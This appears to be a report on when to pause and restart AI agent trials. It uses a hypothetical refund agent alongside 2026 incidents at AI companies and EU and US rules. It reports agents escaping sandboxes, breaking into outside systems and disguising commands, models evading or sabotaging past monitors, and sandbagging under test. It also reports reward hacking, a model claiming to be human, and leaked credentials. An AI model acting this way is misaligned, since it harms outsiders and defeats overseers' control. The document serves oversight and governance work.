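| Overloaded reviewers | A clerk receives more than 25 approvals an hour, or misses more than two of ten planted errors | Narrow: send the agent fewer requests | Add reviewers or keep the lower volume |
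| Dangerous capability | In a test, the agent raises its own limit or reads other customers' card details | Pause the trial and escalate | Check other systems for the same weakness |
| Outside event | The supplier or another user reports a serious failure of the same model or tool | Reassess within one working day | Pause if the failure could affect payments |
| Expiry | Week eight ends | Stop, and let the agent's keys expire | Escalate any request for a new trial |

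If two triggers apply, the retailer should use the stronger response. For example, a double refund also counts as a wrong decision, but it stops the trial even if it is the only error that day.

### Needless stops, tired reviewers and gamed limits

Triggers will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. The disruption depends largely on how much else has to stop with it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused all use of its most advanced models on its research computers for runs that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. A pause that broad made sense because any of those runs might have had the same weakness. OpenAI then reviewed the affected activities one by one to decide which could safely resume. It reports that the new security standards have brought great cost and delays to its research. The company is now building tools that can halt tests by workload,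 type of agent or task, which should make smaller pauses possible.

The retailer can record its needless stops and use them to set better limits for the next trial. Loosening a limit during a trial is riskier, because the team will be most tempted to do it when the agent is performing badly.

Frequent false alarms also wear reviewers down. In the AI company's example, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed flags on flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The retailer could ask reviewers to name the log entry that shows an alarm is false.

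Planted violations measure how many real ones reviewers would catch, and they can also help reviewers stay alert. If the AI company added one realistic violation a day, its reviewers would see a convincing case daily instead of roughly once a week. OpenAI is adding automated tests that regularly check whether its controls work as intended.

People and agents can find ways to stay under a limit. An agent that made four errors a day would never reach the retailer's daily limit of five, though it would be getting 10% of requests wrong. The two-week limit of 20 would catch it on the fifth day. An agent with a $50 limit might pay a $90 refund as two payments of $45, perhaps only because that is the simplest way to complete the request. A limit on the total per order would prevent this. A team that wants its trial to succeed could start counting mistakes only when customers complain.

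If a company penalises a model during training whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. Anthropic therefore modified the training version of its monitor to avoid rewarding evasion. Under the joint guidance, designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

An organisation can also change a limit that has become inconvenient. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Revising a limit can be justified, especially if it was written before anyone had seen the models it applies to. The retailer can make unjustified changes harder by recording its limits before the trial and requiring someone outside the team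 to approve any change in writing.

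## Who can stop a trial, and when may it restart?

Many people should be able to stop an agent, because a needless pause usually just wastes some time. At least two people, including one from outside the team, should have to agree before it restarts, because a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm.

### Who should be able to stop it

Suppose the refunds manager proposed the retailer's trial and hopes for a promotion if it succeeds. An alarm has a 5% chance of being real, and a real fault would cost another $40,000. The expected loss from letting the agent run is $2,000, while having clerks take over for a day costs $160, so the retailer should pause. But if avoiding an awkward conversation with the finance director is worth $3,000 to the manager, the manager will be inclined to let the agent run. Even an honest manager may do this, because people who have spent months on a project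 tend to find innocent explanations convincing.

The five clerks in the trial see the agent's work first, so each of them should be able to pause it without asking. If each clerk would recognise a serious fault half the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is

$$1-0.5^5\approx 97\%$$

Needless pauses add up too. If each clerk stops the agent wrongly once in 100 working days, the trial stops wrongly about once in 20. An hour's pause costs the retailer about $20, so this is a good bargain. (In practice the clerks will influence each other, and if the manager grumbles about the first false alarm, nobody may report the next real one.)

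Other decisions need more authority because they commit the company to a risk. The retailer might divide them like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Any clerk, the on-call engineer or the refunds manager, alone |
| Narrow the trial | The refunds manager |
| Restart after a false alarm | The refunds manager and one person outside the team |
| Restart after harm to customers | The finance director, after a recommendation from the safety committee |
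| Let the business depend on the agent | The chief executive, with a plan for outages |
| Loosen a limit that triggers a pause | The safety committee |
| Set the largest loss the company will accept | The board |

The safety committee could be three people from finance, security and customer service who don't report to the refunds manager. The board doesn't need to discuss a double refund, but the committee should tell the board directly if an executive overrules its decision and restarts the trial. Otherwise, that executive would decide what the board learns about the restart.

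### OpenAI's planned protocol

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began adding a misalignment response protocol to its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol will specify which teams must respond, who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems or notify affected outsiders, and who approves restoration. Making restoration a separate decision is an improvement. In July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after learning that agents had taken over a server, and its account of those days mentions no separate approval to resume.

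On-call responders can end an experiment when the monitoring system pages them about a severe alert. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI safety leaders from different departments, handles broader questions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices independently of management.

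The published plan lists the decisions but does not specify who will make each one or what happens when responders disagree. The 30-minute rule makes the safety, security and research teams responsible for pausing work after a severe alert. If all three must agree, the researchers whose work would stop can block the pause. The rule would be much stronger if any one team could pause the work alone.

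### What stopping takes

Authority to stop a run isn't enough to ensure it stops quickly, as OpenAI found on 20 September 2026. An agent in a training sandbox had reached the public internet and was sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

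Someone who expects a run to stop by itself has little reason to check whether it did. Whether or not that caused the delay in September, a shutdown system should confirm that the agent has stopped and page someone if it hasn't.

OpenAI has since built a central system for tracking and stopping the models on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts output if Control Room goes down, so a breakdown causes a needless stop instead of leaving agents running uncontrolled. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. In September, nearly two and a half hours passed between the acknowledgement and the stop, and a faster switch would have shortened only the time after the decision.

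Automatic stops avoid this delay. OpenAI's training work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safeguards OpenAI published in November. An automatic stop was also supposed to happen in September, so the new one needs regular tests.

Shutting down a model in public use is harder. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models run in data centres around the world, that these centres are built to keep working when parts fail, and that the developer may not control all of them. The retailer only needs to stop its own agent. It can cancel the agent's payment key, then check that both new and queued payments fail.

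Clerks then have to take over the work. Requests the agent hasn't opened are simple to hand back, but it may have promised refunds it never sent, or sent some without recording them. The retailer should keep a list of open cases outside the agent's records, showing the last step that the payment service or mail system confirmed for each case. Without this list, a clerk may pay a customer who has already received a refund.

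A long pause also creates pressure to restart the agent too soon. By month six in the earlier example, the sixteen remaining clerks can handle 800 of the 2,000 daily requests, so a three-day pause leaves 3,600 requests waiting. To clear them in the next six working days, the agent would have to handle 600 requests a day on top of its usual 1,200, when it should be handling fewer than usual. The retailer needs to be able to borrow trained staff from other departments and tell customers that refunds will be late.

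Finally, somebody has to repair the damage the agent did. After the mistaken refunds in the March sale, the retailer has to identify all 3,000 payments, decide which to reclaim, and write to the customers before they spend the money. It also has to correct anything that used the false records, such as the warehouse program that ranks suppliers by their refunds.

Outsiders can't begin their own repairs until someone tells them about the problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities weren't notified until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records, but for about three months the authorities didn't know there was anything to check. In another incident, an OpenAI model published a researcher's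 access token in a public code repository. The company has to cancel a token exposed this way as well as delete the post, because someone may already have copied it.

An AI company may also need to undo what a model has learned. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code and piling caveats onto its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a snapshot from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn it again. With the old tasks, the behaviour would probably have returned within a few days.

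### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's month-long freeze in April was partly due to a backlog of unchecked training tasks. The company had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

The owners of these tasks, which Anthropic calls environments, tested and repaired them during the freeze while other teams rebuilt the software. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run, so the burden of proof was on whoever wanted it back.

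The July break-ins led to further pauses at both companies. Fortune reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra, and reviewed other research case by case. The table lists each company's published conditions for restarting.

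| What stopped | Condition for restarting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to training environments (April) | Repaired environments must pass the rebuilt review | Changes resumed after about a month |
| Anthropic: its own hacking tests of pre-release models | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, a search of recent records, and stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes | Resumed by 31 August |
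| Anthropic: outside testers' hacking tests of pre-release models | Testers must follow its new practices | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | A similar monitor, with manual review or an updated monitor for some | Most training resumed after several weeks, and some environments stayed paused |
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Each kind of work must meet new security requirements | Some resumed quickly, but many Astra and hacking-related workloads were still paused on 18 August |
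| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring | Paused for two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training, tests and tool use of its most capable models (September) | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing | The model that got online will not resume training |

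Most of Anthropic's conditions are specific enough to check. For example, an inspector could establish whether a monitor is running or a sandbox has moved. Anthropic's search of recent records is a useful example of looking beyond the original fault. It found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox software to reach outside resources, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used. None of these misconfigurations had led to a break-in outside the sandbox, and Anthropic was still fixing them when it announced that internal tests had resumed.

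"More evidence of alignment" is harder to check, because OpenAI didn't say how much would be enough. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its old job, but it hasn't published those criteria either.

OpenAI soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. This order was sensible because a total stop would also have halted the research needed to lift the stop.

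### How OpenAI lifted its hold and released Astra

When OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability, it paused any internal work that used the model but didn't yet meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said it would delay its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller runs and tests about the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

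OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the large run had restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. It doesn't give the results of the smaller runs or identify who approved the restart. It reports test results for Astra, but the larger runs that OpenAI had held back were meant to train future versions of the model. Good behaviour by the current version is only indirect evidence of how a successor with much more training will behave.

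The evidence for releasing Astra was more detailed. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face breach and placed tempting targets in the simulated systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

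The absence of failures is encouraging, but by the rule of three, even 100 tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting. It told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures and signs that the model could recognise tests.

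OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. But one of the safeguards supporting the release was a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, so Astra may have become both safer to use and harder to check.

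By 1 September, the delay had led OpenAI to conclude that Astra did reach the Critical level. It still released the model two days later, because its framework allows the release of a dangerous model if the safeguards are strong enough. The delay had also produced more reassuring evidence about Astra's safeguards, which OpenAI judged sufficient 25 days after its first warning.

Astra returned in stages. Before OpenAI's staff could widely use it as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, then go through a period of restricted access. The external release began with a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered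 release frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon. Anyone planning a staged return should expect such complaints and decide in advance what evidence they need to move to the next stage.

The September incident came 23 days after the large run restarted. It involved an internal research model that may have had nothing to do with that run. OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening the isolation of its research systems, but the isolation and the automatic shutdown both still failed. Its monitoring had clearly improved. In July, agents were on the internet for more than eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, compared with about 12 minutes in September.

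OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The pause seems not to have affected its existing products, since on 29 September the company updated Astra's system card with safety information about "dots", always-on agents powered by that model. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had got online and planned a new training run with more alignment work. Starting again means the company doesn't have to show that a patch has removed whatever the abandoned model had learned.

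### A test for restarting

OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026 failed within hours. The company had repaired a server but had not dealt with the impossible tasks that gave agents a reason to attack it. It had little evidence that the repair worked, and the rebuilt server had other flaws. It then launched tens of thousands of agents. These failures suggest that before restarting any trial, an organisation should understand the cause, have someone else check the fix, look for related faults, and plan to bring the agent back in stages.

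Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice in week three. Its log shows that the payment service was slow to confirm the first payment, so the agent treated the payment as failed and tried again. The retailer should be able to reproduce the error as well as explain it. When the retailer tests the agent in a sandbox with a slow dummy payment service, the agent pays twice in 30% of attempts.

Reproducing a fault makes the fix much easier to check. If the fault appeared in 30% of attempts and the fix did nothing, the chance of nine clean attempts in a row would be $0.7^9\approx 4\%$, so nine are enough to meet the usual 5% standard. Checking the fix in live work would take far more requests. For a double payment that happens once in 200 requests, the retailer would need about 600 clean requests, or 15 working days at 40 a day, with real customers' money at risk throughout.

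The fix is to make the payment service reject a second refund for the same order. Someone in finance should check the fix, because the developer who wrote it will probably test the cases they had in mind. For a larger incident, an outside firm can do the check. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings about the July breach and help identify changes.

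The nine clean attempts cover only one kind of double payment. The agent may also repeat store credits or replacement orders when those systems are slow. Testers should look for every action with the same weakness, then search old logs for cases nobody noticed. The search can miss cases, as Anthropic's July review missed a January break-in, so the final condition still applies even if the search finds nothing.

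The agent could spend a week in shadow mode, then a week with a clerk approving every payment. It might then pay ten refunds a day by itself before returning to 40 a day. Each step needs its own pass mark, agreed before the step begins. If the double payment recurs, the retailer should stop the agent again and assume that its own explanation of the cause was wrong or incomplete, rather than add another patch.

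Sometimes nobody can find the cause of a fault. Anthropic never worked out exactly why its shopkeeping agent, Claudius, began claiming to be human. Requiring a full explanation before every restart would end many useful trials, but an unexplained fault could recur at any time. A reasonable compromise is to restart only if the agent's authority is so limited that the organisation could accept the worst plausible repeat. Anthropic could accept that risk in a snack shop, but an organisation could not accept it from an agent that can refund any order without a cap.

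### Judging your own restart

AI companies still decide for themselves whether they have met their restart conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI staff, and the final decision belongs to OpenAI's leaders, who also have to compete with other developers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and that slowing down too much could lose them customers.

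Outsiders may not know about a pause when it happens. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. This was a good reason to pause, but nobody outside the company could check the decision to restart in time to influence it.

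Competition also affects developers' safety commitments. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it withdrew this commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

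The argument that pausing helps reckless rivals has some force against a long halt by a single company, because a careful developer that stopped for two years would lose much of its influence over how others build AI. The argument is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks to repair a sandbox. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after warning about it, and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 even after withdrawing its commitment. A rival's recklessness also doesn't reduce the harm to organisations that a company's own agents break into. Every developer can make the same argument, so if they all accepted it in full, none of them would ever pause.

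Anthropic says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which would let companies slow down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

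Companies also rewrite their rules while applying them. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework while work it had paused over Astra was still on hold. Most of the old text dated from 2023, so it needed revision. But a company that changes the test during a pause can find it hard to show that it passed. The company would be more convincing if it finished the current restart under the old conditions, or stricter ones, and applied any looser rules only to later cases.

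A written argument for restarting would give outsiders something to examine. Other industries use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On 28 September, three days after OpenAI disclosed the latest escape, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Even a rough safety case would have to connect each restart condition to evidence, which OpenAI's announcement of the 28 August restart did not do.

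OpenAI has also begun to disclose more incidents. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six examples of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and it disclosed the 20 September escape within five days. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still chooses how to apply it.

Outside auditors may soon examine some of these decisions. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard. An auditor that depends on a company for its fees also has a reason to be lenient. A company could make leniency harder by giving its auditor the restart conditions on the day a pause begins and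 letting the auditor publish whether the company met them.

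## What do laws and governments require of trials?

Under the EU's AI Act, a trial becomes a deployment when an organisation first uses an AI system for its intended purpose or first offers it to others in the EU, even if the organisation calls this a pilot. The Act's term for this first use is "putting into service". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, interprets the term as including a developer's own use of its system.

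Suppose the online retailer is based in the EU and built its own refund agent. Replaying closed cases and testing in the sandbox come before the legal line. The internal pilot probably comes after it, because five clerks are using the agent to pay real refunds, even though they approve each payment. Shadow mode is harder to place, since the requests are real but nobody acts on the agent's answers.

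For a refund agent, crossing the line has few consequences. The Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" uses in areas such as education, employment and critical infrastructure, and handling refunds is not one of them. But if the refunds manager also has the agent rate the clerks' work, the retailer is using AI to evaluate employees, which is a high-risk use. A pilot can therefore move into a stricter legal category as people informally add new uses, which is also how it becomes essential.

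### The exemption for research and testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies, so if the retailer replays real customers' complaints in a test, it has to follow data protection law. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules. A separate exemption covers systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

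These exemptions matter for the 2026 break-ins because the break-ins happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, in addition to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test. If the exemptions cover such tests, the European Commission may have little power over them under the Act.

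Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use, and suggests drawing the line at a system's release to the company's own staff. Tests before that release would be exempt, but ordinary work after it would be exempt only if the system were used solely for scientific research. On this reading, Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview would be exempt, but the Act might cover the staff use that followed.

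One difficulty is that the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use only if it does so in the EU, and both companies are American. Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply if staff in Europe used the system or its output. A second difficulty is that the wording on own use refers to AI systems, whereas the Act covers general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) when a company places them on the market.

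The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of advanced models have to assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This requirement is easier to apply to a model that the company later sells, because the duty then also covers the model's development. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the requirement is harder for the Commission to apply to that breach.

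Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, focused on the moment a product enters the market or someone starts to use it.

The exclusion for real-world testing may not settle the matter either. The agents reached real systems, but OpenAI had meant to run a closed test, and the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation, done to gather data and check that a system complies with the law. If only deliberate real-world tests count, a company whose agents escape could have fewer duties under these rules than one that openly tests a system on volunteers.

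### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Commission officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

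The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would allow the Commission to get around the exemption.

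The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global revenue. It can fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission may therefore learn a lot about the tests even if it never wins the argument about the exemption.

Its power to take a model off the EU market is less useful here, because a research model isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut the model down and is using another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out which remedies they could require, such as restricting internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problems. That restriction would come closer to addressing what went wrong in July.

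### Supervised tests on real people

The AI Act offers two supervised routes for testing before a full launch. One is the regulatory sandbox under Article 57, which follows a plan agreed between a developer and a public authority. Sandboxes can include tests in real-world conditions. The authority can suspend testing if there is no adequate way to reduce a serious risk. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but must still compensate anyone it harms.

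When a developer reuses personal data that it collected for another purpose, the processing must also not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) describes this condition as particularly challenging. For example, a hospital could use old patient records to develop a system in the sandbox, but could not let that work change those patients' treatment.

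The second route is for high-risk systems tested outside a regulatory sandbox. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* requires the developer to submit a testing plan to the national authority and, in most cases, to register the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. A risky test could therefore go ahead because an overworked authority didn't read the plan in time.

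A test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once by up to six more if it notifies the authority first. Participants generally have to give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the developer to delete their personal data. Some law enforcement tests don't require consent because asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as the test doesn't harm the people involved.

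The developer also has to be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which is difficult for some uses. Suppose an employer tests an agent that screens job applicants and discovers after two months that it wrongly rejected twenty people. The employer can reconsider them only if the jobs are still open. To meet the requirement, it would need to hold the agent's rejections until a person had checked them.

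After a serious incident, the developer must report it and reduce the risk immediately. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. It also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system. A test that meets all the conditions does not count as putting the system into service, so the duties of a full deployment don't apply.

The EU changed several of these rules in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main dates are now:

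| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Wider scope for real-world tests | 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for countries to set up regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2027 |
| Main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

The last of these had been due in August 2026. The regulation attributes the difficulties to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the AI Office may now set up an EU-wide regulatory sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

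The wider scope for testing covers AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws. *Article 60a* of the EU AI Act also lets countries allow such tests for another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft.

The delay gives companies less reason to use the supervised routes. Until December 2027, a company can put many high-risk systems into ordinary use without meeting most of the high-risk duties, so it gains less by accepting a time limit, a consent procedure and an authority's supervision.

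### Pilots in US federal agencies

US federal agencies have a specific exemption for pilots, with no fixed limit on a pilot's size or length. It appears in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum (M-25-21) from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and give people a way to appeal. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using it.

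A pilot is exempt from these practices if it meets four conditions. It must be of "limited scale and duration", and the agency's chief AI officer must certify that it may go ahead. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The memorandum sets no numerical limit for any of these conditions. An agency that handles 5 million benefit claims a year might consider a pilot covering 2% of them limited, but that would be 100,000 claims. The memorandum also doesn't say how long a "limited" pilot can last, whereas a real-world test under the EU Act has to end within a year. The words "when possible" and "where practicable" give agencies more discretion.

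The memorandum is stricter about waivers, which let an agency skip a minimum practice for a system that isn't a pilot. The chief AI officer has to justify each waiver in writing with a risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. The agency also has to publish a summary. A pilot needs a centrally tracked certification but no annual renewal. An official who wants to avoid the minimum practices therefore has a reason to keep calling a system a pilot.

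A year after the memorandum was published, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (April 2026) still referred agencies to it for the definition of a pilot. The guidance requires most agencies to list their pilots in an inventory, along with systems that are in development, in full use or retired. An agency or a member of Congress could compare successive inventories to spot a pilot that has lasted for years. The inventories would be more useful for this if they gave each pilot's approved end date and number of users.

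### Duties on AI companies' internal use

The rules on internal use in California, New York and the EU mostly require a company to assess and report its risks, and let the company decide whether a trial is safe enough.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A company can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, but the law doesn't specify how long a company must test a model before staff use it.

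To count as a catastrophe, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When Mythos Preview ended other employees' computing jobs and leaked company material, the harm was far below this threshold.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands during the July tests, so that breach might have qualified, depending on how a regulator judged the added risk.

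New York's RAISE Act is largely modelled on the Californian law and also covers internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Developers of general-purpose models can choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Pistillo, signatories commit to go ahead with a model's development or use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also have to report how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code goes further than SB 53 because an unacceptable risk is supposed to stop internal use, but the company still makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

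OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code and committed to reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting security incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. Reporting duties do little if the authority has no other way to learn of incidents.

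### When a government stops an AI system

Governments have also stopped or limited AI systems that companies had already released. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in October.

That same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to share information about the framework. If the conditions for a stop are secret, a developer's customers can't judge how likely a stop is or what would end it.

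Withdrawing a model would disrupt a business that depends on it as much as pausing the business's own agent would. In month six of the earlier example, the retailer's agent handles 1,200 requests a day, so losing its model for the roughly 13 working days between those dates would leave about 15,600 requests unhandled. The retailer could switch to another model, but unless it had prepared one in advance, it would be using an untested model on customers.

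California imposed a narrower limit on November 11, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but continued its city service, which was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

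California had barred the cars from freeways instead of pausing the whole service. This was practical because anyone can tell whether a car is on a freeway, and most of the service could continue without freeways. But a car that misunderstands a closure on a freeway might also misunderstand one on a city street, though usually at a lower speed. The decision therefore makes sense only if the cause of the error is specific to freeways or the risk on city streets is acceptable.

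### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the US government a more general power to stop AI systems. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing more than $100 million in computing to develop.

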